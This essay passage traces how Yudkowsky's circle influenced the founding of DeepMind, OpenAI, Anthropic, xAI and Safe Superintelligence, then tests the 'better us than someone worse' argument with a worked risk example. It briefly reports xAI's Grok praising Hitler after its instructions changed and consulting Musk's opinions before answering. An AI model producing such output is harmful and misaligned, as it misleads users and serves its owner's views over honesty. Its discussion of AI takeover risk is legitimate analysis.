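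This forecast was pretty good. Superintelligence didn't arrive in the early 2020s, but by then several groups were working toward AGI with deep neural networks and enormous computers, and the theory of safety was still missing.

Legg shared Yudkowsky's fear but accepted only part of the small-group belief. He agreed that the first powerful AGI would probably be decisive, which would make whoever built it extremely important. But he expected many groups to compete, and he didn't think the Institute would build it first.

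### The Summit and Thiel's money

The Institute also ran a conference called the Singularity Summit, where Hassabis and Legg both spoke in August 2010 while looking for money to start DeepMind. They wanted to meet Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and already one of the Institute's main donors. Yudkowsky introduced them, according to *DoomsdAI*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times profile of him. Hassabis has said he got Thiel's attention by talking about chess, which both had played seriously, before mentioning his company. Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor.

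Hassabis was already interested in AGI before the Summit. He had been a child chess prodigy, then a video game designer, then a neuroscientist, and he had met Legg at University College London. The Institute introduced him to a rich man who didn't think AGI was absurd, and such people were rare. That introduction, rather than an argument, is the firmest causal link between Yudkowsky's circle and any of the labs. DeepMind might have found the money elsewhere, but probably not as quickly.

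Besides Thiel, the circle reached another investor, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In an interview with Holden Karnofsky (GiveWell, 2011), Tallinn said that the Institute was the first group to bring the problem of Friendly AI to his attention, and that pointing it out was by far its most important contribution. The AI developers he talked to weren't necessarily aware of the problem. Tallinn became an early investor in DeepMind and, a decade later, led Anthropic's first big funding round. The circle clearly made him aware of the danger, and he responded partly by funding people who planned to build superintelligence, presumably because he hoped to make them more careful.

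Elon Musk heard about superintelligence from Hassabis, whom he met in 2012. In a conversation at the factory of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, Musk said he was trying to get people to Mars, and Hassabis said he was working on something more important, superintelligence. Musk replied that this was one reason to have a colony on Mars, as a refuge if AI went wrong. Hassabis pointed out that the AI could follow people there. Musk invested in DeepMind, and in June 2014 he told CNBC that he put money into AI companies to keep an eye on the technology rather than to make a return.

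Musk's remark about a refuge suggests that he already had some idea of the danger, but he probably hadn't known that a serious company he didn't control was trying to build superintelligence.

### What Amodei argued in 2013

On October 27, 2013, Karnofsky met with Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director of the Institute, by then called MIRI. He brought two friends from Stanford: Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. MIRI (2014) edited and paraphrased the transcript before publishing it, so the exact words may not be the speakers' own, but their positions are clear. Karnofsky opened by saying that the three friends often told each other they couldn't believe what MIRI was doing.

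Yudkowsky said that civilization wasn't dealing with the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had never had much hope of approaching some AGI project thirty years later, when it was about to destroy the world, and handing over results that would make it safe. Muehlhauser was less sure of the details. He thought the fastest route to AGI was probably a huge, messy combination of machine learning and narrower programs, very different from what MIRI wanted to build. He himself asked how a nonprofit team would build a friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI, and called this "quite a reasonable objection". Yudkowsky said he didn't really think in those terms; he looked at the problem and tried to get resources to attack it.

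Karnofsky thought the problem was far too hard for Yudkowsky and a "self-crafted team". He thought it needed a large, decentralized community of brilliant academics, like the one that works on string theory. He also expected that once people recognized the technology as dangerous, they would cooperate, or governments would take control of it. Yudkowsky said he would find this view much more attractive if he could picture the world going, in five years, from nobody knowing how to build an AGI to everybody knowing how to build a friendly one.

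Amodei never said who would build AGI itself, but his example of a major advance involved a large company making progress piece by piece rather than a small group in a basement. He guessed that within 10 or 20 years Google would build a vision system about as good as the human brain's, and he imagined Google selling it as a component that could fly a plane or guide a robot. He asked whether Yudkowsky would be willing to put it into a friendly AI. Yudkowsky mostly was, provided the system learned in a well-understood way and didn't make decisions.

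Amodei also doubted that the danger was as great as Yudkowsky believed. He suggested that many of the AIs capable of ending the world would first make some crippling mistake about how the world works, so safety and competence might go together. Yudkowsky replied that an AI has to work to be safe but can work without being safe. Amodei later called transparency the "linchpin" of the disagreement, meaning how easily people can see what a system is doing inside. If they could see this easily, they could read an AI's plans and reject the bad ones. Yudkowsky agreed that this was the most likely way the problem could be easier than he feared. Anthropic later made research on the inner workings of AI models one of its main projects.

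The sharpest exchange was about whether Yudkowsky's own group was special. Yudkowsky said other people invented theories of friendly AI but didn't attack them the way a computer security expert would. Amodei asked for an example from any other field. He said it was circular for Yudkowsky to use friendly AI as proof of his rare ability, because the importance of friendly AI was part of the dispute. He also said that if Yudkowsky could make progress and academics couldn't, there had to be a reason. Yudkowsky replied that he was reporting what he saw and didn't need a theory of why.

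They also disagreed about governments. Yudkowsky doubted that a president would now respond to a letter like the one Einstein sent Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. Amodei answered that the geneticist George Church had persuaded Barack Obama to provide $100 million, though he conceded that it took more than one letter.

At one point Yudkowsky said neural networks were still around, "but they lost, right?" Steinhardt was astonished and told him they were the hottest thing in the field. Amodei was soon working on them, first at Baidu, then at Google, and from 2016 at OpenAI.

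By this time Amodei knew the arguments about danger well enough to criticize them. He heard the small-group belief from the person most associated with it, and he didn't accept it in that form. If he later came to think that a handful of people would decide the outcome, it may have been because he saw a handful of companies pull ahead, including one he helped lead.

### Bostrom's book, Musk and Altman

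During the same conversation, Muehlhauser mentioned that he was starting a reading group for *Superintelligence*, a nearly finished book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The book came out in 2014 and brought the circle's concerns to a much bigger audience. In one chapter, Bostrom considers whether a single project could gain a large enough lead to control the world's future, so readers encountered the belief that a small group could do this as a serious academic question.

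Yudkowsky doesn't deserve credit for all of the book's influence. Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence since the 1990s, and Vassar, who once ran the Institute, has said that Bostrom made nearly all of Yudkowsky's points three or four years before him.

Bostrom's book probably gave Musk better arguments for a fear he already had. Musk recommended it in an August 2014 tweet about AI and nuclear weapons, but he had told CNBC about his worries two months earlier, and by then he had known Hassabis for about two years.

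It is easier to trace how the idea reached Altman. *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* reproduces his two essays from early that year, in which he called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic. At the end he thanked the people who had read his drafts, including Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and, especially, Amodei. These were three of the five people in the 2013 conversation, and two of them had argued against MIRI's plans there. The warning reached Altman partly through people who took the danger seriously but doubted that Yudkowsky's team was the answer.

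Altman had another source, his undergraduate adviser at Stanford, who was a mainstream computer scientist. Altman wrote that the adviser had become excited about machine intelligence again because brain research suggested that there might be only one algorithm to find. This is close to Yudkowsky's belief that AGI needed only a few deep insights.

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", had helped DeepMind get funded, and might at some point deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. He also said that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Yudkowsky had by then spent about twenty years warning about AGI, so Altman was surely teasing him as well as thanking him. The claim about DeepMind is true. Altman didn't explain what "critical" meant, but the acknowledgments from 2015 make the claim about OpenAI believable, at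 least if he meant Yudkowsky's ideas rather than his advice.

At about the same time, Altman sent Nate Soares of MIRI a draft of an OpenAI post on planning for AGI. In *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond*, Soares wrote that Altman had reworded some sentences to leave room for more views, sometimes including Soares's, but hadn't engaged with the arguments enough to change his own mind about the important disagreements.

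### Would the labs exist without this circle?

People could learn that machines might surpass them without reading Yudkowsky. Good's argument had been in print since the 1960s. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that technology would make superhuman intelligence possible within thirty years, that the human era would end shortly afterwards, and that extinction was one possible result. Kurzweil's books sold far more copies than anything from the Institute. The technology also came from other people. Ilya Sutskever trained under Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, where they and a colleague built the image-recognition program that made neural networks popular in 2012. Google had started its own neural network project the year before.

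Goertzel, who criticized the Institute's "scary idea", shared Yudkowsky's enthusiasm for small teams. In *What would it take to move rapidly* (2010), he considered whether his own AGI work needed a Manhattan Project or something smaller. He described the smallest team that could make reasonably fast progress, and said his answer had hardly changed in five years. He wanted to build AGI with a small group because he thought it would work and would be good for people. His reasons didn't depend on believing that everyone would die if someone else built it first.

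Some of the most important builders today were not visibly influenced by the circle. Liang Wenfeng made his money from a hedge fund and founded the Chinese lab DeepSeek in 2023 with AGI as its goal. He told an interviewer that year that curiosity drove the project more than any business plan, and that he wanted to test whether human intelligence is essentially language. Mark Zuckerberg set up an AI lab at Facebook in 2013, and in 2025 he promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. He knew about the fear of an AI takeover, because he had publicly dismissed it.

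Liang and Zuckerberg show that people will try to build superintelligence without the small-group belief or much fear of extinction. But they are weaker evidence about how the race began, because joining a race takes much less conviction than starting one. Liang founded DeepSeek after ChatGPT had shown what language models could do, and Zuckerberg's lab spent its first decade mostly on research and products, without making AGI the company's public goal. In 2010, a founder who wanted AGI needed investors who would fund something most experts thought was decades away or silly, and nearly all the people willing to take it seriously read the same few blogs and went to the same conference.

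Yudkowsky's circle probably made companies devoted to AGI appear some years earlier than they otherwise would have, and it influenced who founded and funded them. It also helps explain why their founders talked about extinction, which neither Liang nor Zuckerberg did regularly. But I think it would be too strong to say that the circle caused the labs, because someone would have built large neural networks in any case.

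### Why the ideas caught on

In October 2025 Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter, met Vassar, Jessica Taylor and Zack Davis in coffee shops to talk about how an obscure internet movement had come to matter so much. Metz was writing a book about it. Taylor used to work at MIRI, and Davis is a longtime member of the rationalist community who has become one of its critics. Davis (2025) published a transcript along with some of his emails to Metz.

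Davis asked Metz why he was writing about Yudkowsky rather than Kurzweil, who promised more and was better known. Davis's own answer was that Kurzweil's visions of immortality and superintelligence sounded like religion to most educated people. Yudkowsky presented the same prospect as the conclusion of a general method of reasoning that drew on probability and cognitive science, which people in Silicon Valley found credible.

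Metz pointed out that this was partly deliberate. Yudkowsky had told a mailing list that he didn't have the people he needed to build a friendly AI, and that every movement needs a book. He then wrote hundreds of essays about how to think. Taylor thought this was a good strategy. The Less Wrong forum initially banned discussion of existential risk, which made Yudkowsky look less like someone pushing his own views. Taylor believed he expected people who reasoned better to agree with him eventually.

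Taylor also thought the movement filled a gap for people who want an important mission, because they find few that survive intellectual scrutiny and this one seemed to. She remembered that around 2016 and 2017 people believed there was something "almost only we can do" about AI. One colleague narrowed this to a single person, telling her that humanity wouldn't have a chance without Yudkowsky.

Vassar was more cynical about success, though not about the ideas themselves. He thought demand for apocalyptic warnings grows faster than the credit people get for correct predictions, since Kurzweil's forecasts had turned out surprisingly well, yet Yudkowsky had become better known. But he also insisted that the danger had been obvious to any child since *Frankenstein*. If so, people in Silicon Valley hardly needed an elaborate philosophy to notice it, so Davis's explanation seems more useful.

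These insiders are describing people like themselves, and none of them founded a lab. Their account fits the staff better than the founders. The New York Times reporter who profiled Yudkowsky said he regularly met employees of top AI companies who admitted, a little sheepishly, that Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* fan fiction had inspired their choice of career. A young company benefits greatly from a supply of talented people who already think its work is the most important in the world.

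### What Yudkowsky regrets

Yudkowsky's 2008 confession was about his own abandoned designs, and none of the labs discussed here existed yet. When he has talked about the labs since, he has mostly blamed the people who run them. In 2021 he tweeted that nothing else Musk did could make up for the damage OpenAI's launch had done to humanity's chances of survival. In 2025 he told the New York Times that OpenAI's management was noticeably worse than the rest and some of Anthropic's employees were noticeably better, but that the law should treat all the companies the same and shut them all down.

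In 2013 MIRI worried that someone could use research on friendly AI to build an ordinary AGI. Muehlhauser explained that this concern about secrecy was a large part of the dispute over working with academics. The labs had little use for MIRI's mathematics. They built their systems using neural networks, an approach Yudkowsky thought had lost out, and money from investors he had helped persuade to take AGI seriously.

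## What reasons did the founders give for starting each lab?

When Hassabis and Legg sought funding for DeepMind in 2010, their business plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The founders of the four later labs also wanted to stop the technology from depending on people they didn't trust. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, which had bought DeepMind. Three groups of people who had left OpenAI then started Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. *The Clause That Can’t Fire* (Herbst, 2026) argues that the labs are racing mainly because their leaders fear each other, which fits some of the foundings much better than others.

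### DeepMind: one careful team

Most of the evidence about why Hassabis started DeepMind comes from his own later accounts. In a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), he said that his plan to solve intelligence and then "everything else" had confused the few venture capitalists he could find in Britain, but that he had meant it literally. He intended to build AGI and use it mostly on the big questions in science and medicine. He thought there were too many of these for one lifetime, so he wanted a tool that would help experts in every field work faster. He said that if the company had failed, he would have carried on in a university.

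Hassabis gave a more competitive reason in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), saying that he and his colleagues wanted their company to be the first to build AGI. This isn't strong evidence that he thought the first AGI would decide everything, because scientists like being first even when they only need the tool.

Better evidence comes from Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, which a LessWrong *Book review* quotes at length. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was never part of the Singularity crowd but agreed with them that AI would be safest in the hands of a "singleton", here meaning a single project with no serious rival. Hassabis imagined gathering an elite group of scientists at a secluded research center to build superintelligence carefully. He compared it to the Manhattan Project's site in New Mexico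 and to the space station in *Ender's Game*, a novel in which the military secretly trains a gifted boy to save humanity. Such a team could slow down as it neared superintelligence because nobody would be about to overtake it.

This resembled the "nine people in a basement" idea, but with more people and better funding. It was nearly the opposite of Legg's 2009 proposal to fund several competing teams.

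Money for the plan soon ran short. DeepMind began with a couple of million dollars, and its founders took no salary. Its first program learned to play video games from the pixels on the screen, and for months it couldn't win a single point at Pong. Hassabis wondered whether they had started ten or twenty years too early. The program eventually learned to win, but by late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing because he thought the company had become too expensive and too mainstream.

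In January 2014 Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google for about $500 million. He has said he knew the price was too low but wanted Google's computing power so he could reach AGI sooner. Consistent with this, he turned down a higher offer from Facebook because Zuckerberg didn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also tried to buy the company.

DeepMind's sale to Google came with conditions meant to ensure that the work was done carefully, but they didn't last. Google promised by contract not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* reports that the company has since restructured and its technology now goes to several militaries, including those of the United States and Israel. Hassabis told the magazine that he didn't think he had compromised.

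DeepMind also set up a safety board with outside members, which met at SpaceX. According to Mallaby, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans there and used what they learned to help start a competitor. Hassabis was furious, and the meeting had helped to end the hope of a single project.

The scientific half of the plan has gone much better. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins from their genetic sequences, and the company gave away its predicted structures for all 200 million known proteins. More than three million researchers have used them. But Hassabis is now building AGI in what he calls the most ferocious competitive environment in history. A few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he told Mallaby that this was wartime.

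### OpenAI: anyone but Google

OpenAI's founding is much better documented, because the lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them in order, starting with one that Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent to Musk on the evening of May 25, 2015.

Altman said that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and thought they could get many of the best 50 or so researchers. He suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world, while the staff would be paid like people at a successful start-up. They would obviously comply with all regulation and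 aggressively support it, he said. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation".

Altman made the "better us" argument in a few lines of this email to Musk, three months after publishing his blog post about the danger. He didn't explain what was wrong with Google, perhaps because Musk had tried to stop Google from acquiring DeepMind the year before. The email wasn't meant for the public, which makes it better evidence than a press release. But Altman was also asking a very rich man for help, and he probably had a good idea of what Musk wanted to hear.

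He sent a fuller plan on June 24. The mission was to build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, because spreading the power widely seemed safest. He wanted to start with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View, California. This was about as close as any of the labs came to the "nine people in a basement" idea. Five people would govern the project: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation would use the technology "for the good of the world", and the five would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious.

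Altman apparently saw no conflict between spreading power widely and letting five people, four of them billionaires, decide the hard cases. Musk, who replied "Agree on all", apparently saw none either. Altman also suggested delaying a public letter about regulation until the project had started.

By November they had replaced the five governors with a board of Altman, Musk and Sutskever, plus two outsiders to be elected later. Altman wanted the bylaws to require the board's consent before OpenAI released anything that might endanger humanity. Musk thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, so he told Brockman to announce a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't.

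### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk gave a more personal reason for starting OpenAI. He testified on April 28, 2026, that it exists because Larry Page, the Google co-founder who bought DeepMind, called him a "speciesist" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Page meant someone who unfairly prefers humans to future digital life.

Accounts differ on what Page said. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk testified that he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page said that would be fine as long as the AI survived. This is a stark version of the succession view, the idea that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace us. *Who Controls AI?* (Corn, 2023) summarizes a milder account from The New York Times, in which Page predicted that humans and AI would merge and that different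 kinds of intelligence would compete, and he seemed pleased about it. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a speciesist. In this version, Page doesn't say he would accept human extinction. Roytburg's report includes no response from Page.

Musk's story conflicts with the date the Times gave for the argument, which it placed at a party for his 44th birthday. He turned 44 on June 28, 2015, almost five weeks after Altman proposed the lab and four days after Musk agreed to the plan. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk places the argument at a birthday party in 2013, early enough to have mattered, and the two men may well have argued more than once. But the quarrel can explain at most why Musk agreed, because Altman proposed the lab and had his own reasons.

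Musk's private emails from the time suggest a somewhat different fear. In February 2016 he wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad news if the company won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He didn't mention Page or speciesism. He feared a single project with no rivals, which Hassabis thought would be safest.

Hassabis told Fortune that OpenAI's founders watched his Go program, AlphaGo, beat a champion and "wanted a piece of that action". But the famous match took place in March 2016, three months after OpenAI launched.

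Musk and Altman gave nearly the same reason for founding OpenAI, ten years apart. In April 2016, Musk emailed an aide that they had created OpenAI because AI's power should be widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person". The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) quotes Altman as testifying that they started it partly because they didn't think AGI could be under the control of "any one person". In court, the two men disagreed about which of them had abandoned that aim.

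### How open was OpenAI meant to be?

OpenAI's founders announced it on December 11, 2015, as a nonprofit with no need to make money for investors. They wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and be spread as broadly and evenly as possible. They said they would encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. They thought that when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

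OpenAI's announcement was milder than the emails. Its only remark about danger was that it was hard to imagine how much damage human-level AI could do if people built or used it incorrectly, and it didn't mention Google or extinction. In his draft, Musk had warned against letting the power of digital intelligence become "overly concentrated", and Altman had included a similar line in his, but both were cut. Brockman wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group, partly because that would help with recruiting. Outsiders could still see that OpenAI was meant as an alternative to Google, and Fortune (2023) later wrote that the new lab "aimed to be everything DeepMind and Google were not".

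In a draft reply to a magazine's fact-checker, Brockman wrote that spreading AI widely might be safe because many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. This works only if no agent can suddenly become far more capable than the rest. If an intelligence explosion is possible, publishing everything might help the least careful group start one.

Three weeks after the launch, someone sent Musk almost this objection, with a link to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander asking whether AI should be open. Musk forwarded it to his co-founders. In a reply that Musk endorsed with "Yup", Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to start being less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing everything was good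 for recruitment in the meantime.

That one word is awkward for Musk because he testified in 2026 that he had wanted the opposite of Google, "an open-source non-profit". His co-founders didn't hide their view completely. Brockman's draft for the magazine also said that giving away research might not be the best approach in the long term. But anyone who read only the announcement would have expected OpenAI to stay much more open than its founders expected.

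### What happened to the nonprofit

OpenAI was competing with DeepMind from its first day. On the morning of OpenAI's announcement, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI huge counteroffers. Within a day, OpenAI had raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000.

Building AI still looked like a race that a small group could win. In February 2016 Sutskever wrote that key ideas were still missing, that top people produced such ideas, and that large clusters of computers mattered less. This was close to what Yudkowsky had believed. Sutskever soon changed his mind. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published in its defense, he reported in June 2017 that a lab now needed 10 to 100 times as much computing power to compete as before. A month later he wanted to go from 600 specialized chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. He also guessed that AGI would need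 less than $10 billion of hardware in total, but donors were unlikely to give anywhere near that much.

That summer, Musk and the others agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, then fought over who would control it. Musk left in February 2018. The next year OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, and Microsoft became its most important backer. By the time of the trial, OpenAI was worth about $730 billion.

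The OpenAI board's power to protect humanity lasted until November 2023. The directors removed Altman that month, but hundreds of employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The directors most worried about the speed of his plans lost their seats.

### Anthropic: from cooperation to competition

By then a group of OpenAI's leaders had decided that it needed a safer rival. Dario Amodei had worried publicly about racing several years before he left. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, quotes a podcast from July 2017, when OpenAI's technical safety team consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. Amodei said that the people then working on AGI all thought safety was important, but he didn't know whether that would last once more organizations saw how powerful AI was. He feared an arms race in which companies neglected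 safety to be first, and he hoped they could be persuaded to cooperate.

That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that Hedley made slides for OpenAI's executives about how to avert a "catastrophic" arms race. One possibility was a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO to make sure AI was deployed safely. Hedley recalled that Brockman didn't see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept returning to the same questions: "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

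The slides date from 2017, but Brockman's reply is his memory of a meeting nine years earlier. His emails contain evidence for both sides. Just before OpenAI's launch, he wrote that he wanted people to talk about humanity winning rather than any one group or company. In July 2017 he sent Musk a plan in which OpenAI would be a nonprofit until the end of the year, a for-profit from 2018, and eventually a government project, with two question marks in place of a date. So he had at least thought about handing AGI over to someone else, but he had set a date only for becoming a for-profit. He also had a practical point, because a lab that couldn't afford to keep up would have little influence in any coalition.

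Alexander describes the next few years as a struggle between Amodei's safety faction and Brockman's business faction, which Brockman's side usually won. Alexander's essay defends AI leaders against the charge that their warnings are marketing, so showing that Amodei was worried early helps his case. But his description of Amodei is unflattering. He says Amodei was anxious almost to the point of paranoia and kept insisting that OpenAI's work was too dangerous to release.

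Distrust of Altman was another reason. Amodei and Sutskever both wrote memos about him while they worked at OpenAI. In Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), the New Yorker's reporters call these and other staff documents "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". These are allegations by people who later competed with him, though Amodei wrote his before he had a company to promote.

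Amodei has been milder in public. In November 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he hadn't left over the Microsoft deal or a dislike of commercial products. He had helped to commercialize GPT-3 himself. He said the disagreement was about how to do such things, and that rather than keep arguing unproductively with someone else's vision, it was better to leave with people you trusted and carry out your own. This fits the memos reasonably well, because if he didn't trust the people in charge, no particular policy change would have kept him there.

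Seven former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic in 2021. When they announced $124 million in funding that May, they talked about making large AI systems more reliable and easier to steer and interpret, and didn't mention a race. The company later gave a fuller explanation in its March 2023 statement on safety and in the constitution for its Claude models. Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. In the 2023 statement, Anthropic also argued that some dangers appear only in the largest models, so researchers need such models to study them.

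The first half of this argument is the same as the one in Altman's email to Musk, with "developers less focused on safety" in place of Google. Amodei had described the same fear in 2017, but at that time he hoped the labs would cooperate. Now he proposed that Anthropic compete well enough that the others would have to copy its good habits, which he called a "race to the top".

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within eight months. But even a cautious lab puts competitive pressure on the others. In 2022 Anthropic had built a chatbot and not released it. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumor that Anthropic was about to launch. Anthropic's caution therefore delayed competition very little, and ChatGPT set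 off a much faster race.

By 2026 Anthropic, like OpenAI, was preparing to sell shares to the public. That September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and said that the company was "gambling with our lives".

### xAI: the truth-seeking machine

Musk's reasons for founding xAI began with his anger at OpenAI. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* reports the three phases he described in court. He was excited about his co-founders at first, then lost confidence in them, and in late 2022 concluded that they were betraying their promise. Microsoft's plan to invest $10 billion in OpenAI alarmed him. In February 2023 he complained on Twitter that OpenAI had been created as an open-source nonprofit to counterbalance Google but had become a closed, profit-maximizing company effectively controlled by Microsoft. In March he founded xAI and signed an open letter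 asking all labs to pause training their most powerful models for six months.

OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and couldn't stand to see the others succeed without him. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), Altman added that Musk had tried to kill OpenAI, partly by launching a competitor and trying to poach its staff. This account and Musk's could both be true, since Musk could have lost a power struggle and still be right that OpenAI changed.

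In April 2023 Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that he wanted to offer a third option in AI because he disliked having only two serious contenders, Google and the partnership of OpenAI and Microsoft. He also thought OpenAI was training its models to be politically correct, which to him meant training them to lie. He wanted to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that tried to understand the universe. He said such an AI would be unlikely to destroy humanity because humans are an interesting part of the universe.

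This is a much thinner safety plan than the ones at the other labs. It assumes that engineers can reliably give an AI a love of truth, which is itself an alignment problem. Even if they can, an AI that finds people interesting wouldn't necessarily treat them well, just as biologists' interest in fruit flies doesn't benefit the flies. In 2025 Musk gave a more resigned reason. He said the dangers had slowed him down a little, but AI was going to happen with or without him, so he could either be a spectator or a participant.

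xAI has struggled to make its chatbot, Grok, truth-seeking. In July 2025 the company changed Grok's instructions to make it less politically correct, and Grok started praising Hitler. xAI apologized. Days later, users noticed that a new version sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, and xAI corrected that too.

Musk created a third contender but has since merged it into SpaceX, which he controls. The LessWrong reviewer remarks that Musk's old warnings about one big corporation controlling AI are strange to read now.

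### Safe Superintelligence: back to the small team

Ilya Sutskever said the least about what was wrong with the lab he left. He had written memos about Altman and voted with the board to remove him, then changed sides within days. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman and his colleagues. One month later he started a company to build safe superintelligence. His memos are more consistent with starting that company than with his farewell message, though people often write kind things when they leave a job.

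He and his co-founders, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, didn't mention OpenAI in their announcement, but they described almost everything they wanted to avoid about it. They called the company a "straight-shot" lab with one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. It would have no product cycles to distract it, and its business model would protect safety from short-term commercial pressure. They planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while always keeping safety ahead, and they wanted a small team of the world's best engineers and researchers.

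Fourteen years after DeepMind's founding, Sutskever returned to something like Hassabis's secluded research center. Unlike Hassabis, he faced several rivals who wouldn't wait, which weakened the plan. It also depended on investors who would accept years without revenue. He found them easily, and by April 2025 they valued the company at $32 billion, although it had no product.

Sutskever's company had trouble shielding itself from competition. Meta tried to buy it in 2025, and when Sutskever refused, Meta hired Gross instead. That November Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he might not take the straight shot. He said superintelligence could take longer than he had expected, and he had come to think that people needed to see powerful AI in the world to understand it. He now thought he would release the technology gradually even on the straight-shot plan, which is roughly what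 OpenAI says it does.

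## Does the argument "better us than someone worse" hold?

Altman made the "better us" argument to Musk in a few lines of email in 2015, and Anthropic later adopted a fuller version as its strategy. It sounds like common sense, because if someone is going to build superintelligence anyway, it's presumably better for that person to be careful. But it gives you a reason to start a lab only if four things are true:

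1. Someone will build superintelligence whether or not you do.
2. It matters how careful the builder is.
3. You would be more careful than whoever would lead without you.
4. Your joining won't make the race much faster or more dangerous.

In public, founders have mostly defended the first and third.

### An example that breaks even

Suppose some founders think the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% if they stay out. If they start a lab, they have a 30% chance of leading when superintelligence arrives, and their care would then cut the risk by 10 percentage points. But one more competitor makes everyone hurry, which adds 3 points whoever leads. The risk becomes 13% if they lead and 23% if they don't:

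0.3 × 13% + 0.7 × 23% = 20%

The expected benefit of leading is 0.3 × 10 = 3 points, which the 3-point harm from joining cancels out. The founders would spend years of their lives and billions of dollars of other people's money and leave the world exactly as safe as before. These numbers are made up, but the example shows that all four premises can be roughly true without giving anyone a good reason to start a lab.

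| Change to the example | Risk if they stay out | Risk if they join | Effect of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| They have a 15% chance of leading | 20% | 21.5% | +1.5 points |
| Their leading cuts the risk by only 5 points | 20% | 21.5% | +1.5 points |
| Their joining adds 6 points | 20% | 23% | +3 points |
| Their joining adds nothing | 20% | 17% | −3 points |
| There is a 50% chance that nobody else would build it | 10% | 20% | +10 points |

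The result depends most on the first premise, that someone else would build superintelligence anyway. If there is an even chance that nobody else would, the founders double the risk by joining. Even a 15% chance would worsen the result by 3 percentage points, as much as doubling the harm from the extra competition would. Each percentage point of extinction risk equals, on average, about 80 million deaths among people now alive.

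This premise was much weaker for the earliest founders. In 2010 Hassabis and Legg could hardly point to a well-funded rival who was about to build AGI carelessly. In 2015 Altman could point to Google, partly because it had bought DeepMind. Anthropic's founders could point to OpenAI, and by 2023 Musk could point to all of them. Each new lab made it more likely that someone would build superintelligence anyway, so founders who acted on the argument strengthened it for those who came later.

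The second premise depends on how hard alignment is. If Yudkowsky and colleagues are right that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, a careful leader barely reduces the risk, and the harm from joining the race remains. If alignment turns out to be easy, a careless leader will probably manage it too. The argument is strongest if alignment is hard enough that careless people would fail but careful people would succeed. Most of the founders seem to think this is the case we're in, and they may be right, but it's also the case in which their own work matters most.

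### Did the new labs speed up the race?

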